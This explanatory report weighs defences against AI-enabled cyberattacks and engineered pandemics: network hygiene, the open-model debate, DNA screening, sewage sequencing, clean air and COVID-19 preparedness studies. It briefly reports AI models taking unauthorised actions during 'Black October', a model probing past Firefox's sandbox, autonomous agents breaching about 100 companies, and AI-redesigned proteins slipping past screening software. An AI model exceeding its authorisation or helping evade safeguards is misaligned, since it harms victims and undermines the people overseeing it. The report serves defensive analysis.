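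Strong authentication requires more than a password. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second proof of identity reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99% across the business accounts they studied. The type of proof matters when an attacker targets a particular person. In a 2019 study by Google and two universities, codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Physical security keys stopped all three kinds of attack. AI makes it easy to write a convincing message for each victim, so more attacks will probably resemble targeted ones, which text-message codes stop less often. Authentication also doesn't stop attackers who don't need to log in, as with the GitLab flaw.

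Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. Network segmentation similarly limits which machines can connect to each other. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 machines on one undivided network. An intruder who takes over one of them can try to attack the other 999. If the hospital divides the network into 20 equal compartments, the intruder can reach only 49 others before having to break through a barrier. Each barrier also gives the hospital another chance to detect the intruder.

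The benefits of these two measures are harder to quantify because they depend on how well each network is set up and whether anyone is watching it. The Firefox experiment provides some indirect evidence. The browser applies least privilege inside a single program by restricting what its own parts may do, so one memory flaw was not enough for GLM-5.3. But the model kept looking until it found a way past the restrictions.

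Many organisations still haven't adopted long-established security measures. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, lists the lapses that let attackers into most networks. They include administrator pages open to the internet, logins without a second factor, out-of-date software, accounts with too much access, networks that aren't split into segments, and broken logging. Fixing these would have been worthwhile even before AI models could hack.

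### Black October

In October 2026, companies and governments disclosed so many serious flaws and break-ins that security experts began calling the month Black October. In *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, Lake (2026) reports that attackers used AI in some cases, human error caused others, and in a few, AI models took actions that nobody had authorised.

The most far-reaching disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI models found two flaws in it that were about ten years old. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had not yet seen attackers use them. By 26 October it had seen attacks, and it gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Lake's account does not establish that the attackers also used AI, and people were exploiting newly announced flaws within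 days long before AI could help.

AI's role is much clearer in a campaign that began on 25 September. Over a few weeks, an attacker used AI agents, working alone, to target more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to a Reuters investigation described in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). More than nine in ten attempts failed, but this hardly mattered because the AI models cost the attacker only about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in.

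*Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that members of a ransomware operation kept more control, having AI carry out steps that a human approved. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations. In mid-October an autonomous model spent two days attacking OpenCode, a programming service. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

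These accounts do not establish the total damage. The largest suspected loss came at the end of the month, when the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid reports that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert mentions the case in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but warns against reading much into it, because the industry has a very long history of thefts. Given that history, the timing of the suspected theft during Black October is not evidence that AI caused it.

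The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of harm, since defenders who search harder have more flaws to disclose. Even so, emergency patches take staff away from other work, and the Wall Street Journal reported that cyber incident responders were under strain. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. He thinks the imbalance could be temporary if AI becomes able to install patches without interrupting normal operations.

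### Disaster or costly adjustment

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that fears about open models were exaggerated. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities and had been public for over a month without much visible effect. He expected more incidents, with existing trends accelerating rather than the risk changing suddenly.

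Critics replied that people worried about AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert checked and found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert's complaint about Wiblin's statement is fair, but Anthropic's was vague enough to fit almost anything that happened in October.

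By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also pointed out that a working attack is only one step towards harm. Someone using the Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

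The timing weakens his original argument. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders spent those weeks patching. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if criminals had received the model in April, when defenders had no head start. A month is also a short test, since attackers need time to learn a new tool, and by the end of October the results were already less reassuring.

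People who predict disaster rarely specify what would count as one. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic's work, and attackers are known to have exploited two of those vulnerabilities. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the low number is also roughly what one would expect if private disclosure gave maintainers time to patch before the details became public, so it doesn't settle the question.

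In July, before GLM-5.3 existed, Saxe argued against restricting models. He says that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software with AI before they release it. In his view, AI adds less for skilled attackers than for defenders, because those attackers could already get into almost any organisation by ordinary means. He would make strong closed models widely available, with monitoring for abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he considers dependence on Chinese models a greater danger than the help American ones would give attackers.

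The argument that restriction handicaps defenders has some support. When the AI company Hugging Face was attacked in July, a closed model refused to help, so the company turned to an open-weight one. The autumn campaign against 1,200 websites fits Saxe's account less well. He thought attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where the provider can watch and block them, but this attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside models from DeepSeek. Because the attacker used both closed and open-weight models, the campaign is also weak evidence against open weights in particular.

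Saxe's point about skilled attackers also overlooks the targets that become profitable when an attack costs only $50. Suppose that breaking into a small clinic would earn a criminal $500 on average. If the break-in takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it loses money. At $50 it is profitable, even though the clinic's security is no worse. The software can also run on modest equipment. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), a programmer writing as jyn estimates that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 needs only $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware.

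So far, 2026 looks more like a costly adjustment than a disaster. The attacks have hurt companies and individuals but haven't caused the general breakdown of public infrastructure that the worst warnings suggested. This could change as open-weight models improve. Organizations also differ widely in their defenses, and low-cost attacks are a greater danger to a water utility with no security staff than to a browser maker that ships updates every week.

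### Operators with few security staff

A small hospital or water utility gets little direct benefit from a tool that finds software flaws, because it didn't write its software and can't repair it. One person may be responsible for installing every supplier's updates on top of other IT work.

Spending power also matters. The programmer Simon Willison records a blunt version of the problem, in which defenders can secure a system only by spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will. No small utility can do this alone, but organisations that use the same code can share the cost. If 10,000 organisations each paid $20 towards checking a common open-source library, they would have $200,000, about what Ament and colleagues spent attacking both browsers. The special-purpose software that runs pumps and valves has fewer users to share the cost.

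In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action. They warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, so every organisation has to get ready. Resilience planning in general rests on a similar assumption. However, a utility may lack the staff to act on the warning.

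In its action plan for cyber defence, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and keeping the strongest models within a small group of organisations. In a later appeal for collective defence, it wrote that security teams for critical infrastructure have long lacked resources and need a surge of tools and support. It wants organisations to share verified fixes, so that one organisation's work can protect many others. According to the security company SOCRadar, it also asks that hospitals, water utilities and local governments get access to defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on support. Governments would help fund services that lack staff or money, and would coordinate the response to incidents. OpenAI suggests judging the effort by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain incidents and whether the fixes work, which are much better measures than the number of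 flaws found.

The proposal for a large public programme to buy defensive AI addresses a real shortage, though OpenAI would profit from it. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a plan to reach smaller operators through intermediaries, which makes sense for organisations that could not run the tools themselves. It also concentrates risk, because an intruder who breaks into one intermediary could reach all of its customers. The investigators in Guadeloupe were considering whether an intruder had used a similar route through an IT supplier.

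The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that a focus on keeping advanced models away from bad actors may divert resources from upgrading cyber infrastructure. That risk is real where the same officials and budgets cover both. But a short delay in a model's spread costs a utility nothing, so restrictions and upgrades conflict only if governments use one as an excuse to neglect the other.

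SANS, a security training organisation, says the measures that CISA and its partners recommend for infrastructure are practical and straightforward to deploy. It adds that connecting industrial equipment to the internet is a business risk that the operator should document and review regularly. A utility that disconnects a pump controller from the internet removes a remote attacker's easiest way to reach it, whatever flaws the controller has.

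Even simple security fixes take a long time to make at every utility. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a two-person team needed one week at each to disconnect exposed equipment, add a second login step and divide the network, 200 teams would take about five years, while open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks within 4 to 7 months. Equipment suppliers could reach many of these systems sooner by making secure settings the default and installing updates remotely where that is safe. The teams could then start with the utilities that no supplier still supports.

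## Detecting and blocking biological attacks

A society can defend itself against an engineered pandemic in several layers. DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders, and laboratories can look for outbreaks before doctors notice them. Respirators and clean air can slow the spread while companies make vaccines and drugs. The urgency of this work depends partly on how much AI already helps attackers.

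### How much AI helps an attacker

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

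Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. So few people succeeded in either group that the result doesn't show AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the heaviest users of AI did no better on the task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

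The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025, AI models' high scores on biology tests overstated how much the models helped beginners in a real laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it that way. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker, but the short time limit and only four hours of training in how to use AI made it harder. The trial also excluded people with real laboratory training, who may be the more dangerous group.

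Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. These decisions were precautions, so they don't contradict the trial.

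The companies' judgements in 2026 are more worrying. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has not judged any model to have crossed its next threshold, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. But it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

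Anthropic's evidence for its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came partly from expert teams who used it on difficult research problems. In results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they gave no team more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls below the threshold but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. MCNAIR's outside review of the previous model notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need many human participants. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

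Independent testing also points to steady improvement. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic defence, found that the model answered about 61% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, compared with about 22% for human experts. The model scored only three percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous flagship model and did worse than it on some other tests. SecureBio saw no clear jump in ability between the two.

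The mid-2025 trial cannot give a figure for late 2026, but it is still somewhat useful. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so anyone can probably now get a model as capable as those in the trial, without safeguards. Newer models probably help more. The remaining obstacle for beginners is skilled manual work, which could matter less if machines did more of that work. OpenAI has begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much simulated laboratory work a model can do on its own. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern.

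### Screening DNA orders

Most of the cost of screening DNA orders is specialists' time. Software flags any sequence that closely matches a known dangerous organism or toxin, and a specialist must examine each match, though many are false alarms.

Screening does not cover the whole market. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, wrote that the members of an industry consortium supplied an estimated 80% of the world market and screened orders voluntarily. Nobody regularly checked whether they followed their own standard, and he presumed that cost kept many other suppliers from screening. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would face screening about 80% of the time, but one who looked for a supplier that didn't screen might never face it.

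Most suppliers entered 2026 with no general legal duty to screen. In 2024 the US government adopted rules that would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union, and early in 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it of American suppliers. Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers.

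Compulsory screening would also have to cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that such a machine should work only while connected to an outside screening service, because someone could extract a list of dangerous sequences stored on the machine and learn which threats it omits. He co-founded SecureDNA, which offers free screening and encrypts each order to keep the customer's design hidden from the service. It can also hide newly discovered threats among harmless decoys, so scientists can add a sequence to the screening list without revealing that it is dangerous.

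AI can also redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while possibly keeping its function, so software that searches for familiar sequences could miss it. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues worked entirely on computers, using AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran these through four screening programs, which failed to flag many of them.

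The researchers then worked with the software's developers to improve it before publishing, much as people do with software flaws. After the updates, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would work, and a 3% miss rate is too high if an attacker can keep trying. Still, defenders found this weakness first and repaired most of it within months, though suppliers then had to install the update.

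Safeguards on AI models can support screening. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade screening. An early version with outside filters switched off rarely refused, but OpenAI corrected this before release. Suppliers cannot count on an open-weight model to refuse, so they have to keep testing their own screening software against new AI tools.

Esvelt estimates that universal screening could cut unauthorised access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold, but he accepts that well-resourced groups could avoid it by doing without commercial suppliers. His estimate is a rough judgement, and he has a stake in one of the screening systems. Screening is still among the cheapest layers of defence, and it acts before anyone is infected.

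### Finding an outbreak early

Most tests for infection are sensitive but look for one known organism, so they can miss something new or deliberately altered. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, in short fragments called reads. A computer sorts the reads by origin and looks for anything suspicious, such as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common week after week.

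Sewage is useful for detecting outbreaks because one sample covers thousands of people, including those who feel well. Esvelt is especially concerned about an infection that spreads widely before it makes anyone ill, as HIV did. Doctors could not detect such a pandemic from symptoms, but its genetic material would still increase in sewage. He suggests sequencing sewage from airports and arriving aircraft, where a new infection is likely to appear early.

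Viruses that infect people are hard to detect in sewage because very little of the genetic material there comes from them. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how little for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, by combining sequencing data from four earlier studies with local infection rates. When 1% of the local population caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus's estimated share of all sequencing reads ranged from about 4 in 10 billion to about 2 in 10 million, depending on the study. Differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

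The number of reads, or sequencing depth, therefore determines how early a laboratory can detect an outbreak. At that infection rate, a billion reads would include about 240 from the virus under the most favourable estimate and probably none under the least favourable. Ten times as many reads allow a laboratory to detect an outbreak at about a tenth of the size, but cost nearly ten times as much.

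A laboratory can reduce the cost of detection by using chemical probes to pick out the genetic material of chosen virus groups before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would make it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 before 0.01% of the local population had caught it. However, probes may miss unexpected organisms, which are the main thing a pathogen-agnostic system is meant to detect. A sensible programme would sequence samples both with and without probes, and use the probes to track a threat once the broader method had found it.

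The benefit of an earlier alarm is easiest to count in doublings:

doublings saved = log₂(share infected at the later alarm ÷ share infected at the earlier alarm)

Suppose that doctors would notice a new disease once 1% of a city had caught it, and that sequencing would detect it at 0.01%. Sequencing would then raise the alarm log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings earlier, which is 20 days if infections double every three days. In a city of five million, 500 people would have been infected by then instead of 50,000. Laboratory delays quickly shrink this lead. If transporting, sequencing and analysing the samples takes a week, infections grow fivefold and the alarm comes at 2,500 infections.

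Hospitals can also sequence samples from patients with unexplained illnesses. A sick person's sample often contains much more of the organism than sewage does, but somebody first has to fall ill, see a doctor and get the test. Benoit and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven years of such testing on nearly 5,000 samples, mostly of spinal fluid, at the University of California, San Francisco. The test detected about 63% of nervous system infections and rarely gave a false positive, so it is more useful as an addition to ordinary tests than as a replacement for them.

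Esvelt estimated in 2022 that sequencing sewage at all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic global version at major air hubs might cost only tens of millions, and he expected prices to keep falling. Any single figure is doubtful, however, because the wide range Grimm and colleagues found means that a system that works cheaply in one city could need hundreds of times as many sequencing reads in another.

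False alarms are also a problem. If 300 sites each ran a test every week, and one test in a thousand gave a false alarm, officials would face about 16 false alarms a year. They need a quick way to confirm a signal, and they need to decide in advance what to do next. Otherwise they may spend the 20 days arguing over whether the outbreak is real.

### Respirators, clean air and ultraviolet light

Physical protection works against unidentified pathogens because a filter removes airborne particles whatever virus they carry. US workplace regulators assume that an ordinary half-face respirator, properly fitted, cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth, and that some powered respirators with a full facepiece, which use a battery-driven fan to push filtered air to the wearer, cut it to a thousandth.

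Trials in health workers have been less encouraging. Radonovich and colleagues (2019) compared N95 respirators with ordinary medical masks at US clinics over several winters. Laboratory-confirmed influenza occurred in 8.2% of the respirator group and 7.2% of the mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants wore the equipment near patients but could catch influenza elsewhere, so the trial tested a workplace policy more than the respirator itself. The result suggests that giving people good equipment in an emergency achieves little unless they wear it properly wherever they are at risk.

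Esvelt wants essential workers to have a powered respirator that is comfortable enough to wear all day, leaves the face visible, and lets the wearer drink. It should still protect someone who wears it badly or lifts part of the mask to adjust it. It should also be safe to take off, because touching a contaminated surface can infect someone. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet developed such equipment at a reasonable cost, but that doing so probably required no fundamental advance.

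Cleaning indoor air protects people without requiring them to act. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of virus, the concentration in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the removal rate. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding portable filters equivalent to six more changes an hour makes removal four times as fast and cuts the concentration to a quarter. Aircraft cabins get more than 20 changes an hour, according to Esvelt, but most buildings would need expensive and often noisy equipment to match that.

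How much clean air slows an epidemic also depends on where people catch the disease. Suppose each infected person infects three others, half of them at home and half in shared buildings. If clean air cuts transmission in shared buildings by three quarters, each person infects about 1.9 others instead of 3. In the tenth round of infection, a single initial case then leads to about 540 new cases instead of 59,000 (1.875¹⁰ and 3¹⁰). The outbreak still grows, though much more slowly, and respirators, testing or cleaner air at home would have to bring the number each person infects below one.

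Studies in real buildings have so far provided only modest evidence that cleaning the air reduces infections. In Italy, Buonanno and colleagues found much lower COVID-19 rates in classrooms with mechanical ventilation, but the schools that had it may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of air filters in three Australian care homes, published in 2024, found fewer respiratory infections with the filters on, but the difference could have been due to chance. A later Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four care homes had a similar result. Neither trial could reliably detect a small benefit, and residents could catch infections in places the equipment didn't cover.

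Far-ultraviolet light might clean the air faster. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually direct it at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, between about 200 and 230 nanometres, and barely penetrates the outermost layers of skin and eyes, so lamps could shine on occupied space. In a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-ultraviolet lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by more than 90%.

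How well far-UVC light works depends heavily on how much exposure regulators consider safe. Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the microbes exposed. When he wrote, the American guideline for skin allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day, while an international body allowed 23. Spread evenly over eight hours, the American limit would let the lamps kill 90% of microbes in one or two minutes. Under the international limit, this would take 20 to 40 minutes, too slow to protect two people in conversation. Esvelt expects further research to justify higher limits, but studies of long-term exposure in people are still scarce. The lamps also produce some ozone, which is a reason to use them with good ventilation.

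No trial has shown that far-ultraviolet light slows an outbreak among people. Esvelt proposed a simple test. An organisation with many sites would install the lamps at all of them, switch them on at a randomly chosen half, and test the occupants for infections over a year. Such a trial would be far more useful than another chamber experiment.

He also hopes that employers will pay for the lamps to reduce sick leave, but this looks difficult on his own figures. He put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and US losses from common infections at about $2,000 a year per worker. With ten workers in that space, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year per worker, so they would have to prevent between half and all of the losses to break even. Much cheaper lamps could be worth buying for this purpose. Until then, governments would probably have to pay for protection whose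 main benefit comes in a pandemic.

### Medicine for an unknown organism

Developers can do much of the work on a vaccine before they know which pathogen it must target. Factories that make mRNA vaccines can switch to a new target without rebuilding the production line. Researchers can develop prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, so that they only need to adjust the prototype when a new member of the family appears. Regulators can agree on trial designs, and governments can reserve manufacturing capacity and stockpile supplies such as vials and syringes.

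Esvelt supports factories around the world that can make vaccines quickly. He also supports a trial design that would start during an outbreak, combine the first two phases of testing, and vaccinate the contacts of each known case. Vaccinating contacts would gather evidence where infections are most likely and might also slow the outbreak. He favours drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses as well.

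He would not rely on any of them. An attacker who knows which drugs and vaccines exist can look for a way around them, and scientists still have no vaccine for some natural viruses, including HIV. Distribution is also slow, and he told 80,000 Hours that even a vaccine approved within 100 days would come much too late against a pathogen released in several places at once. This argues strongly against spending most of the money on medicine, as the US pandemic plan he cites proposed to do, but it does little to justify neglecting medicine, because a late vaccine could still save many people who had avoided infection until then thanks to respirators and clean air.

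Rapid tests have a better chance of arriving in time. Most outbreaks would shrink if everyone in an affected area could take a sensitive test each day and those infected stayed at home, though both conditions are hard to meet. Where daily testing is impossible, Esvelt suggests a phone system that shows users how many steps of contact separate them from the nearest known case. People could then become more careful before the infection reached their friends, and those at no special risk could carry on as usual. Phone makers could build the system in advance and leave it switched off until an emergency.

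### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt's plan combines these layers so that each makes up for a weakness in the others. Delay keeps dangerous knowledge and materials from spreading while the other layers are being built. Detection lets a government know when to hand out its protective equipment. Defence then prevents infections until the outbreak ends or medicine becomes available. The delay layer includes DNA screening and two proposals: a treaty against experiments meant to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a requirement that those who fund or conduct risky research insure against the worst outcomes.

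The plan is based on Esvelt's view of who would attack. He thinks governments have little use for a weapon that would spread back to their own people, and that they can usually be deterred. He worries mainly about what he calls zealots, a small number of people who want mass death for its own sake. Only a credible public demonstration that an attack would fail might deter them, so good defences could prevent some attacks as well as limit the damage from others.

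He also believes biology currently favours the attacker. One person could start an outbreak that grows exponentially, while defenders have to protect millions of people through supply chains that grow much more slowly. The attacker chooses the time and place. In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he said that once people learn to build such agents, many could cause a pandemic and everyone else could do little about it.

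Two cases suggest that the attacker's position is weaker than this, though neither is very reassuring about the future. Esvelt cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme had a graduate-trained virologist, to show that people with both skill and murderous intent exist. But the cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and it did its worst damage with a chemical weapon. It was working in the 1990s, however, with much poorer tools than exist today. The low success rate in the trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that instructions alone are not enough, but the trial tested beginners, and Esvelt estimated in 2022 that some 30,000 people with doctorates had relevant skills.

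Esvelt thought those people were held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, because nobody had yet identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He wrote before AI models could answer virology questions better than experts. A model that helped someone acquire that knowledge would weaken the first stage of the plan even if every laboratory observed the treaty. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, therefore matters more to his argument than the help novices get with known ones.

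Attackers have less of an advantage against respirators and clean air, which block the airborne route that many pathogens share. Esvelt therefore concludes that a civilisation could become "virtually immune" to catastrophic misuse of biology. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because the respirator he describes did not exist when he wrote, no trial has shown that the lamps for cleaning air reduce transmission, and people will still catch diseases at home, where few would use either protection all day.

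The plan is easier to defend if it covers only essential workers, about a seventh of the population. Esvelt estimates that a stockpile for them would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per worker, equipping some 49 million people in the United States would cost up to about $15 billion. The government could begin with reusable respirators that are already on sale and replace them as better ones appear. It would also have to store them close to the workers, since a 20-day warning is of little use if delivery takes a month.

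## What pandemics show about the value of preparedness

Pandemics are the best-documented test of preparing for a disaster that prevention did not stop. Before 2020, many governments had written pandemic plans, stocked equipment and let outside experts grade their readiness. COVID-19 then reached almost every country within months, so researchers could compare countries' grades with their deaths from the disease.

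### Whether preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

The best-known grades for preparedness come from the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published it in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100, and the United States came first in the first edition. Five of its six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, the risk environment, covers wider conditions such as how effective the government is and how much confidence people have in it.

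*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

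Part of the explanation is that countries with good laboratories detect more of their COVID-19 deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) linked higher preparedness to more complete records. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and have many old people, who were far more likely to die from the virus. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that the puzzle came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began earlier.

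Two large studies corrected for these problems and still disagreed. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. They used estimates that allow for under-reporting, and analysed infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, income and likely past exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, which alone explained about 47% of the variation between countries, and for other factors such as income, body weight and smoking. After these adjustments, neither the index nor the World Health Organization's own evaluations had a meaningful link with either outcome.

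Countries with higher trust had fewer infections, though trust was not linked to the fatality ratio. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that, if the link with infections is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and raising people's trust in one another to that level would have cut them by about 40%. The study cannot establish that the link is causal, because it compares whole countries and cannot separate trust from everything else that trusting societies have in common.

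Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparedness. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

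mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates for each age group

Suppose two countries with equal populations each had 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the older country would have had 40,000 and the younger one 10,000. Their ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.5 and 2, so by this measure the older country did four times as well, even though the same share of its people died.

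Before this adjustment, Ledesma and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.11) between a country's score and its excess death rate. After it, the correlation was −0.39. When they also accounted for national income, a score ten points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.42 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. If preparedness caused this difference, the benefit would be large.

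Both teams took their estimates of deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, so their studies differ mainly in what they measured and how they adjusted it. Deaths per person equal infections per person times deaths per infection. If prepared countries did slightly better on both, researchers could find no clear link between preparedness and either rate, but still find one between preparedness and deaths per person.

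The order of the adjustments matters too. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income first and then looked for an effect of preparedness in the remainder, whereas Ledesma and colleagues estimated the two together. Rich countries usually have higher scores, so removing income first also removes some of whatever preparedness did. In a simple linear model,

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − r²)

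where r is the correlation between income and preparedness. If r were 0.7, the method would report only about half the true effect. This probably explains part of the disagreement but not all of it, because trust also tends to be higher in rich countries and its link with infections survived the same treatment.

The positive finding is fragile, however. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their death estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared, and only the risk environment still predicted lower mortality. They note that these alternatives rely more heavily on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. But all such estimates involve modelling for countries with poor records, and a model that estimates more deaths where health systems are weak could produce some of the link. The income-adjusted result for the overall score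 also has a p-value of 0.0015, above the cut-off of 0.0009 that the researchers set because they were testing 57 measures. Some of the researchers also came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-publishes the index, according to the GHS Index website.

A more recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of the modelling by using only the 59 countries that had complete monthly death records and index scores. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the advanced economies and within the emerging ones, the link mostly lost statistical significance. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, so this does not rule one out, but it suggests that the index largely measures how rich and stable a country is.

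Jang and colleagues found that two of the six categories, early detection and the risk environment, predicted lower mortality in 2021. Health system capacity mattered less than they had expected. This ranking is tentative because the categories overlap a good deal, but the risk environment was also the one category whose link to mortality held in the 2023 study whichever death data were used.

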